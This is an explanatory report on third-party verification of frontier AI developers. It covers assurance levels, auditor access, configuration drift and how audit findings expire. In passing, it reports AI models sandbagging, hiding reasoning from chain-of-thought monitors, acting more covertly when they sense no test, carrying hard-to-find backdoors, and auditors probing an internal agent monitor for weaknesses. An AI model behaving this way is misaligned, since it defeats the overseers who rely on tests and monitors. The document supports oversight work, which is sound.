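# Continuous and Periodic Third-Party Verification of AI Developers, and How Verifiers Detect Deception

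## What is third-party verification of an AI developer?

In third-party verification of an AI developer, an organisation that the developer neither owns nor controls checks the developer's claims about the safety and security of its AI. The developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or close to the best performance of their time. They publish many claims about these systems, mostly in system cards, the reports that accompany a new release. Much of the vocabulary of AI auditing comes from accountants, who have checked companies' financial claims since the nineteenth century.

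AI developers commonly make claims like "We tested this model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and we followed our release rule." To check the testing claim, an outsider would need to know which version of the model the company tested and whether customers now get that version. They would also need to know what the tasks were, how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out, and whether the filters that block dangerous requests were on. If the model refused every hacking request, the test showed little about what it could do for someone who gets past the refusals. To check the release claim, the outsider would need the text of the rule, the test result that managers compared with it, the record of who approved the release, and probably a conversation with someone involved in the decision. Very little of this is public. Even complete evidence about this model would not show whether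 the company runs another, untested model that only its staff can use.

### Audits, evaluations and who carries them out

The fullest set of definitions comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than forty authors from research institutes, universities and testing organisations. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it, such as giving a model a set of hacking tasks. Verification in the narrow sense means confirming that one specific claim is true, such as a company's claim that it ran the tests it described. An audit, which can include both, is a structured examination of claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a conclusion with a stated level of confidence.

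An audit gives its readers assurance, meaning evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from the professional body for internal auditors.

Auditors also sort checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, the company examines itself. The tests may be run by its safety team or by an internal audit department, which reports directly to the board so that the managers being examined do not control the findings. A second-party check comes from someone with a stake in a transaction, such as a bank that tests a model before buying access to it. A third-party check comes from an organisation outside both the company and the transaction. Some checks are harder to classify. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic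 tested each other's models, and although neither owns the other, they are direct competitors and so have a stake in each other's results.

Outsiders have less motive than insiders to interpret information about an AI developer favorably, but they usually have much less information to work with. Most of the practical debate about third-party verification is about how to give outsiders enough information without leaking trade secrets or material that would help an attacker.

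### What the auditor gets to see

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at one point in its training, and a company may hold many of them. Most customers never access the weights. Their software sends inputs to the company's servers and receives outputs through an interface called an API.

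With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and studies outputs, as a customer would. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering) or the probabilities it assigned to alternative words. White-box access covers everything in the model, including the weights and the full record of its internal computations. The level of access matters for the cyberattack claim because a black-box tester who gets a useless answer often cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or withheld it. A tester who can also read the chain of thought may find a working attack there that the final answer left out.

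Even full access to the model would not show whether managers followed the release rule, though. Brundage and colleagues therefore list a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, logs, training data and source code. They also include special versions of the model, such as "helpful-only" models that the company has not trained to refuse.

Among these documents, the safety case matters especially to auditors. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a model with some hacking ability, a developer might argue that the model cannot complete a serious attack unaided, that filters stop most requests where it could help a skilled attacker, and that monitoring catches repeated attempts. Because the argument is laid out in steps, auditors can challenge each one.

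Testing by outsiders can fall far short of an audit, as an early case shows. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it let a team at the Alignment Research Center test the model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI reported in its system card that the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and did not have the version that was released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The team later became a separate organisation, METR, and asked people not to describe its work on GPT-4 or on Anthropic's Claude as auditing. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to report its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally committed to considering those findings before release.

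### A single check and a continuing one

An auditor who confirms the cyberattack claim in March confirms it only for the system as it was then. In April the company may loosen a filter, rewrite the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, or connect the model to a new tool. Any of these changes can make the finding out of date, even if the model's weights stay the same. This is called configuration drift, and it is the main reason to keep checking after the first report, whether at fixed intervals, after each major change, or continuously through automated checks.

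How often an auditor checks is separate from how deeply. A program that sends test questions to a public API every hour is continuous but black-box, while a team that spends one week on the company's premises reading everything it asks for has deep access only for that week. Frequency has some effect on honesty, since a company that knows the date of the next visit can prepare for it, but an hourly test of the public product will reveal nothing about a model that only employees use.

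### Error and deception

Suppose the company reported a low score on its hacking tests when the true score is high. This may have been a mistake, if the testing software crashed on long tasks and counted each crash as a failure without anyone noticing. Or the company may have intended to mislead, if staff tested five checkpoints and reported the weakest. The published claim is equally false in both cases.

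Finding deception requires very different methods from finding mistakes. An auditor who reruns the tests with working software will find the crash, but rerunning them on the checkpoint that the company hands over will reproduce the low score and lend it credibility. When a company is merely mistaken, its records are honest if imperfect evidence, and its staff have every reason to help. When it is deceiving the auditor, its records may be false, or true but incomplete, and the people who know the most have a reason to keep quiet. The auditor therefore needs a way to establish completeness, meaning that nothing relevant was withheld, which is much harder than checking the documents the company provided.

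AI models can themselves behave deceptively. A model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. If the company has not noticed, it is mistaken rather than deceptive, but the evidence is still unreliable and the auditor has to allow for that.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors have long used two grades of assurance to tell readers how much confidence to place in a conclusion. Limited assurance comes from a review, in which the accountant mostly questions management and looks for figures that seem odd. The accountant then gives a negative conclusion, that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. Reasonable assurance, which is high but short of certainty, comes from a full audit. The auditor tests the company's controls, samples transactions, and confirms balances with banks and customers,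 then gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects.

The sample audit conclusions in a paper by Brundage and colleagues show the same contrast. After three weeks with an API, an auditor might report that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". An auditor who looked in only a few places could truthfully say this. After some months with deeper access, the auditor might instead report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rule. These conclusions belong to the lowest two of the four AI Assurance Levels that the paper proposes. Only the highest level aims to rule out significant deception by the company.

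Even reasonable assurance is weak against fraud, partly because a random sample can easily miss a single falsified record. Suppose a company keeps a thousand test logs, and fifty of them contain honest mistakes. An auditor who draws sixty logs at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the fifty in the sample. If somebody has falsified one log to hide a dangerous result, the same sample has a 6% chance of including it, and the auditor still has to recognise the forgery. If the company removed that log before handing over the rest, no sample of any size would include it.

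Auditors also rely on written representations, in which managers formally state that certain facts are true. These guard against carelessness, because signing one makes people check, but a manager who is already lying will sign anyway.

Enron and Wirecard fit this reasoning. Both collapsed amid accounting fraud after auditors had passed their accounts for years. The public tends to believe that a clean audit means there was no fraud, but auditors promise less than that. Accountants call this difference the expectations gap. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an auditing regime for AI must either say openly which kinds of deception it does not cover, or use unusually deep access and laborious testing, backed by strong penalties for misrepresentation. Otherwise, readers of an audit may assume protection that it does not offer.

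### Practice at the end of 2025

No full frontier AI audit, as *Frontier AI Auditing* defines it, had taken place by December 2025. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the growing practice of outside testing and found that most evaluators had black-box access through an API, and many had only the access available to the public. Companies took part voluntarily and negotiated each contract privately, so outsiders rarely knew what the evaluator could examine or publish. Testing usually lasted a few weeks at most, and sometimes only days. Each test covered one model at one point in time, with no arrangement to test it again after the company changed it.

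Evaluators also faced more mundane problems. Some companies limited the number of queries so tightly that testing was very slow, updated the model partway through testing, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy. Companies often declined to promise that they would not train on the evaluators' questions, which could spoil those questions for later use.

A few engagements went further. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, with deeper access than most. METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest level they define. As far as they knew, access in such pilots with nonprofits still consisted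 of API testing, chains of thought, helpful-only versions of models, a limited set of documents, private assurances from the company and a single staff interview.

The survey's obvious weakness is that several of its authors work for the organisations that do the testing and would gain from more access, and that it relied on the authors' own experience where published sources ran out. But the other accounts from the same year reached similar conclusions. Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance concentrated on narrow technical questions, with little sign that it reached company-wide governance. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), valued third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add independent methods, but acknowledged that its member firms used them differently and that no prescribed standards existed.

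Part of the problem, Brundage and colleagues found, was that company statements, especially about how well safeguards work, were often too vague for verification in the narrow sense. An auditor can check the example at the start of this section because it refers to a test and a rule, but has nothing to confirm when a company says it takes cyber risk seriously.

The field was also small. The same authors estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI for safety from outside the companies. These organisations recur most often:

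- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is an American nonprofit think tank that went public in January 2026. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, wants to make third-party auditing "effective and universal", as he put it in announcing *The Launch of AVERI*.
- METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. METR takes no money from AI companies but does use free access to their models.
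- Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, meaning AI that covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, it is now a public benefit corporation, and in 2026 it began a pilot with staff working inside OpenAI.
- Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for examining how models behave and what happens inside them.
- GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a research institute; four of its researchers co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.
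- The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of such groups, formed in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Transluce founded and chairs it, as Transluce's *Governance* page records.

The independence of these groups is disputed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment may depend on what the evaluator finds. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the Forum's twelve members share staff and board members with one another and with the industry, and grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Rules about ownership and payment do not cover these ties.

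## What does each assurance level require, and what can it detect?

Even an independent auditor can examine only part of a company, so readers of an audit need to know how much they can infer about the rest. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose in January 2026. Auditors would assign a level to each audit to show how confident they are in their conclusions about the company's safety and security.

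An auditor could in principle report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Unfavourable conclusions often take less access to establish than reassuring ones. For example, a single working cyberattack obtained through the public API proves that the model can produce one. The assurance levels matter most for reassuring conclusions, where the auditor has to report that something did not happen or does not exist.

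### How an accurate finding can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give a wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. It happens, even when nobody lies, if someone examines part of the company, or a simplified picture of it, and treats the result as true of the whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error.

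The first is portfolio blindness: an auditor may correctly find that the main chatbot is well controlled while a riskier model is running elsewhere in the company. A frontier AI company runs many systems at once, including older checkpoints, partner previews, versions tuned for one customer, research models, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

A live product's configuration can drift after an audit. The product can also differ from the audited system on the first day, if the auditor tests a trial copy with different filters and tools.

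A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe. A model may refuse every openly harmful request and still help with an attack when a user splits the job into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. Academic researchers demonstrated this before it appeared in real misuse. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside strong controls.

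Finally, a company can have strong product security but weak internal security. Its public API may have strict logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, while the machines that store the model weights are poorly protected. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters the auditor tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research-related trade secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

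The proposed remedy is to audit the whole company. The lead auditor should combine evidence about models and systems, governance, and computing hardware. Hardware matters because a company cannot train or run a hidden model without chips. An auditor who knows only about the models the company listed cannot independently check whether the list is complete.

### What each level adds

The table compares the four levels. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Compute accounting means tracking the use of computing hardware so that undeclared training or use of models would show up as a gap. Hardware attestation is a signed record, produced by a chip, of the software it runs. Access is cumulative, so each column includes the access in the columns to its left.

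| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access to systems | API access to several versions, with chains of thought; safety filters on or off | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs | White-box access to all models; training data; compute accounting | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; live settings open to inspection |
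| Access to the organisation | Organisation chart, written representations, a few key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents; staff in several departments | Any process, decision or relevant employee; internal safety messages | Full access for several separate teams; inspections at short notice |
| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; document review | Rerunning some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; matching the audited model to the deployed one | Automated monitoring of models and computing; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware attestation; destructive tests of sample chips; unannounced inspections; whistleblower bounties |
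| Who audits | One organisation or a small team | Accredited evaluators under a lead auditor | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company | Accredited lead auditors and many specialists, probably with government involvement |
| Example conclusion | No evidence that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The company's test results hold up, and staff followed the release rule | No undisclosed training run above the agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for evasion |
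| Can detect | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Sloppiness; gaps between policy and practice; cherry-picked results | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
| Cannot detect | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems; abilities that are hard to draw out | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampering in the chip supply chain | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
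| Untested assumption | The company's statements are true | The sample is typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The designers of the checks foresaw every workable way to cheat |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system and takes the company's word for most of the rest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not qualify as an audit in some other fields, but they include it because it gives better evidence than self-assessment.

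Their example of recent work at this level is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It based this argument on three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable on long and complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

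Between late August and late October 2025, METR checked this argument against non-public evidence from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and calls with staff. The documents included the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team.

Many of the questions came from a checklist of assumptions that had to be true for METR's assessment to stand. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Another concerned training pressure on the chain of thought. If a company penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out suspicious reasoning that monitors would otherwise see. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its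 report.

This is a good result for a fairly shallow review, but it depended on Anthropic looking for the problem and admitting to it. A company that preferred its first answer could have repeated it, and METR would have had little evidence to contradict it. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, as an independent check. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies.

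METR had to take some of Anthropic's other claims on trust. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind each model had grown since the previous one. It also had only Anthropic's statement that no employee had reported a breach of the company's safety policy related to sabotage.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but listed three significant and nine minor issues with the report. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might have learned to pursue bad aims without writing about them, and Anthropic's tests could have missed this. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement and made no changes.

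An AAL-2 auditor relies much less on the company's answers. To check the chain-of-thought question, for example, they could look for the penalties in samples of the training logs. They also rerun some of the company's tests, read the records of release decisions, and ask staff in several departments how those decisions work in practice. They can compare statistical patterns in the outputs to check that the model they examined is the one customers get, which rules out some configuration drift.

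The auditor still has to assume that the sample represents the rest of the company and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Error and deception are harder to separate here than the table suggests. Brundage and colleagues say AAL-2 can detect cherry-picked test results, and a company that publishes only its most favourable results may well be doing so on purpose. AAL-2 can probably expose deception that leaves traces in the sampled records, but it offers little protection against someone who has thought about which records the auditor will sample.

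At AAL-3, auditors in principle no longer depend on a sample. Every company activity is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it, and auditors may investigate any system or decision that concerns them. The long engagement matters because a company could otherwise start a hidden project soon after the auditors left. Auditors who follow major decisions as they happen also see the evidence before anyone has had much time to tamper with it.

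AAL-3 auditors still have to trust their own monitoring, which runs on or beside the company's infrastructure. Someone who controls that infrastructure may be able to feed it false data. Brundage and colleagues accept that a party who expects the company to take every chance to cheat would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

At AAL-4, auditors treat the monitoring equipment as a possible target. They destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and specialists attack the verification system itself. Several teams with no shared dependencies repeat the work, so that one corrupted tool or dishonest auditor cannot compromise all of it. The standard comes from arms control, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can, and its intended uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Existing auditing literature has no settled definition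 of "very high assurance", so this level has less precedent than the lower ones.

### One claim at all four levels

It is hard to check a company's claim that it has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. The verifier has to establish that something did not happen, and studying the known models does not help.

At AAL-1 the auditor gets a signed statement from managers and perhaps talks to the staff responsible. The auditor can check whether the two accounts agree, but can honestly report only that the company confirmed the claim in writing.

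An AAL-2 auditor also gets records of how the company allocated its computing power, with samples of the training logs. If a team forgot to declare a large experiment, the auditor may notice that the records don't add up. But the company wrote those records and could have left out a whole group of chips, so Brundage and colleagues list undisclosed training runs among the things AAL-2 cannot detect.

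At AAL-3, the auditor can use compute accounting to calculate how much chip time is missing from the developer's logs. For example, a company with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days (100,000 × 24 × 90). If the logs of declared work account for 95% of that, 10.8 million chip-hours are missing, enough to keep 5,000 chips busy for the whole period. Repairs and idle time may explain most of the gap, but unless the auditor can confirm this, they can rule out only undeclared runs that would need more than the missing chip-hours. The claim being verified therefore needs to specify an agreed run size. The logs also need cryptographic protection so that any later changes leave a trace.

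The sums would still balance if the company trained the model on chips unknown to the auditor, or if false software recorded the training as ordinary customer traffic. The AAL-4 methods address both possibilities. Hardware attestation makes it harder to misreport what a known chip is doing. Unannounced inspections and bounties for employees who reveal unaccounted computing power can help auditors find unknown chips. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors using all these methods to detect even relatively small hidden training runs.

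### Costs and forecasts

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty throughout, that an AAL-1 audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. The shared estimate for the top two levels looks especially rough, because AAL-4 adds several independent teams and physical hardware testing to everything in AAL-3, and they considered AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote.

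They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their forecasts in January 2026 were as follows:

- AAL-1 was already achievable.
- AAL-2 would become feasible in early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods.
- AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027, if significant investment began soon.
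- AAL-4 might follow in late 2027, on the same condition.

A pilot that METR began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provides some evidence on the AAL-2 forecast. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. It covered each company's situation over a four-week window, whereas most earlier assessments had looked at one model at its release. In its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, METR reported that the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access let it put a bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It added that such an assessment could be repeated periodically.

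That is a large part of the move from AAL-1 to AAL-2, and it happened roughly on schedule. But the pilot dealt with only one kind of risk, while the company-wide audit Brundage and colleagues envisage would also cover others, including misuse by customers and the theft of weights. The pilot makes their forecast look reasonable for access to leading companies that volunteer, but it is weaker evidence on whether auditors could complete a full AAL-2 audit.

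AAL-3 was much further from existing practice. Its auditors would need white-box access to every model in the company. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al.) found that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private.

### Time, access and distrust on one scale

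As the level rises, the audit gets longer, access gets deeper, and the auditor trusts the company less, but in practice these can vary separately. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, meaning that the evaluator worked inside the company. Three weeks is a typical AAL-1 duration, but employee-like access to live internal systems goes well beyond AAL-1.

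METR's 2025 review also mixes features of AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR read Anthropic's full, unredacted safety argument, and Brundage and colleagues give unredacted safety cases as an example of AAL-2 access. But METR relied on Anthropic's results and its own earlier measurements rather than collecting new test results for the review, although private testing is a standard AAL-1 method. Calling both this review and three weeks of API-only testing "AAL-1" hides most of what a reader would want to know about them.

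There are decent reasons to group duration, access and assumptions into one level. Deep access is of little use if an auditor has no time to use it, and an auditor who distrusts the company has to keep monitoring it. A single label is also much easier for an insurer or a customer to use than a long description of terms. The label seems to work best as shorthand for a typical package, provided the audit report also states the actual duration, access and assumptions. Brundage and colleagues want reports to state their scope and exclusions alongside the level.

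The closest rival is the three-level scheme that Charnock and colleagues published in the same month, in their paper on dangerous capability evaluations. They separate what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They then combine these into three Access Levels:

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information. Evaluators can see the chain of thought, switch filters on and off, and test helpful-only versions. They get at least 20 business days.
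- AL2 adds grey-box access and substantial information. Evaluators can fine-tune the model on their own data, see the probabilities of its output words, and read detailed descriptions of the company's test methods.
- AL3 adds white-box access and comprehensive information, including full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. It allows more than 20 business days.

The paper matches these levels to three standards in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is an interpretation, since the Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it precisely, and the paper acknowledges that other readings are possible. Evaluators who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had one week, less than even the lowest level requires.

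Charnock and colleagues state that a company need not offer the same level in all three respects, and they suggest using the scheme as a menu. They also warn that one kind of access cannot simply replace another. For example, a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) may be very hard to find from outside, even with the full training data.

AL3 and AAL-3 are very different despite their similar names. The Access Levels describe what an evaluator receives for testing a particular model, usually before release. They include no records of computing power, no interviews and no right to look into the company's other projects. An evaluator with AL3 access would therefore have hardly more evidence on the claim about undisclosed training runs than one with AL1. Of the two schemes, only the AALs are designed to support conclusions about a whole company, though the Access Levels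 specify more precisely what the evaluator had when the question is about one model's abilities.

Even basic access labels differ somewhat between the two schemes. Brundage and colleagues include chains of thought and the model's raw scores for possible next words in the "black-box" access of AAL-1, although elsewhere in the paper they class chains of thought and word probabilities as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues class chains of thought as black-box and word scores as grey-box. An evaluator with both would fit AAL-1 in Brundage's scheme and partly meet AL2 in Charnock's. A contract that promises only "black-box access" could therefore leave the parties arguing over what the evaluator may see.

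*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, some of whose authors also worked on the Access Levels, sets out seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle beforehand, rather than a series of levels. The questions are what the evaluators may examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern their work, what they publish, and to whom they take serious concerns. Each question has its own options, so an assessment may, for example, be continuous but end in a short summary, or last a week and end in a detailed public report.

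This describes the mixed cases above far better than a single number. It also covers publication and escalation, which the AAL table leaves out even though they determine whether anyone outside hears of a problem. However, the seven answers do not give an overall level of confidence, so readers have to work out from the details whether to rely on the result.

Another proposal came in May 2026 from AVERI, which Brundage co-founded, and Apollo Research. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) deals with tests for loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control in a way that is extremely costly or impossible to reverse. It addresses a growing weakness in the kind of testing AAL-1 depends on. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better because of it.

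When researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model to remove passages where it considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reading the chain of thought can miss test awareness, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found unwritten signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning. An AAL-1 auditor, who sees the chain of thought but not the internal activity, would have found only the 0.8%.

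Apollo Research and AVERI therefore proposed a higher minimum level of access for such tests, including the raw chain of thought, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the ability to fine-tune, and access to the model's internal activity. The last two go beyond AAL-1. Apollo Research earns its income from this kind of evaluation and would benefit from the access, but the experiments suggest that a reassuring AAL-1 result on deceptive behaviour deserves less confidence than it once did.

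Another proposal is parity, under which outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary. Parity keeps up with new methods without anyone rewriting the requirements. But a company that tests little internally could give outsiders little access too, so parity also needs a fixed minimum.

How deep auditors' access should go remains unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats output-only audits as insufficient for rigorous safety assessment, but finds it still unclear how to balance deeper access against the risk of theft, misuse or disclosure. Brundage and colleagues describe their levels as preliminary sketches and call for policy analysis on how to design an oversight body for auditors that would specify them more rigorously. When AVERI launched, Brundage wrote that their paper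 offers "only a vision" and that real auditing standards need much more detail. He called AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, an early "bronze standard". It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The missing detail includes basic matters, such as when a company should let auditors see information about its training process, and whether they should read it on the company's premises or on its laptops.

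## How long does an audit finding stay true?

An audit finding describes a company as it was during the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because AI companies constantly change their systems.

An audit finding can go out of date when the company loosens a filter, rewrites the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), or adds a tool. A model that could only describe a cyberattack, for example, may be able to carry out part of one once it can run code. The company may also release a later checkpoint under the same product name. Or it may change the routing software, which decides which model answers each request, and start sending some requests to a model the auditor never tested.

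A finding can also become outdated when the company has changed nothing. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, includes outside research among its reasons to retest a model, because other people may discover ways to draw more capability from it.

Businesses that build on someone else's model have the same problem. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that their systems may pass a test today and fail it tomorrow because the provider quietly updated the model. The same test can also give different scores on different days without an update, so a changed score doesn't prove that the system changed.

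Some findings last much longer than others. A finding that staff followed the release rule in March will always be true, although over time it becomes a weaker guide to how staff will handle the next release. A finding about the abilities of one saved checkpoint also lasts fairly well, because the checkpoint's weights stay the same. Findings about the live product probably go out of date fastest, since they depend on the checkpoint, system prompt, filters, tools and routing, any of which can change.

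Makers of security products already face this problem under the Common Criteria, the international standard that laboratories use to certify firewalls, routers and the like. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) explains that a certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When the maker releases a security patch, customers can either install it and leave the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known vulnerability. Certificates can be extended to minor updates, but patches come out faster than the extensions. Customers also change settings, for example to support an old device, and nobody warns them that the certificate no longer applies.

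Patel draws partly on personal experience at one laboratory and gives no figures for how often this happens. But the patch problem follows directly from certifying a fixed version, and AI developers would face it too. When a company improves its filters after someone finds a way around them, the product becomes safer but the audit goes out of date. A rule that cancelled the audit after every change would discourage such repairs.

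### A simple model of expiry

As an illustration, suppose that changes large enough to make an audit finding no longer apply occur at random at an average rate r. The probability that the finding still holds after time t is exp(−rt). If one such change happens every 30 days on average, the finding has a 63% chance of still holding after 14 days and a 5% chance after 90. The 30-day figure is an assumption, not a measurement of any company.

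People rely on an audit until the next one, so the chance that its finding is still true, averaged over that interval, matters more. For audits T days apart, this average is (1 − exp(−rT)) / rT. With yearly audits, the latest finding holds about 8% of the time, because a finding that lasts about 30 days covers about 8% of a year. Auditing four times as often, every 90 days, raises the figure to only 32%. To reach 90%, auditors would have to return about every six days.

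The model is simplified. Real changes differ in importance, and a new filter for biology questions may not affect a finding about cyberattacks. Changes also probably cluster around releases instead of arriving evenly. A retest may also give the same result, so an expired finding isn't necessarily false, but readers no longer have good grounds to rely on it.

Companies also announce some changes, which lets auditors time their rechecks. Suppose the company reports every material change and auditors finish rechecking the finding five days later. The finding then holds for about 30 days in every 35, or 86% of the time, and auditors do about ten rechecks a year. With the same number of audits on fixed dates, the finding would hold only about 59% of the time. This advantage disappears if the company doesn't report its changes and nobody else detects them.

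### Matching the timing to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each claim about as often as the facts behind it change. Governance, safety culture and security practices change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review of whether the controls worked and whether managers made sound decisions. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, such as the API's behaviour, configuration and use. It would log changes and alert the auditors when the system departed from the settings they had approved.

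Besides the speed of change, Brundage and colleagues would consider how much a claim matters for risk, how uncertain it is, and what assurance level the audit is meant to reach.

UK AISI suggests more specific triggers for testing a model's abilities. One is the model overtaking the previous best performance on general benchmarks, even if its training is still under way. Others are a significant update, a new tool such as web search, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), and a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Several of these could occur without a change to the model's weights, so an auditor who watched only for new model versions would miss them.

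### Live certification and material changes

An ordinary certificate stays valid until its expiry date unless someone withdraws it. Brundage and colleagues describe live certification, in which a certificate would also lapse or drop to a lower level when its stated conditions no longer held. The certificate would name the model version, the safety configuration and the way customers reach the model. The company would tell auditors about planned changes, and the auditors would keep the record of conditions current. If a material change occurred, the auditors would flag or downgrade the certificate until they had reviewed the change.

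*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a stronger version, in which a system's permission to operate would depend on its certificate. Authorities could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, a change beyond the approved scope, or a change in the regulator's limits. They could also do so if the original evidence proved inaccurate or incomplete, which would cover a company that deceived the auditor and then changed nothing. A public, cryptographically protected log would show insurers, regulators and operators the same current status for the certificate.

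Companies with information security certificates already have to maintain their controls continuously, and aviation firms have to seek an amended approval if a change means they no longer meet the requirements. But AI developers may change their products far more often, and the effects of those changes can be subtle or gradual.

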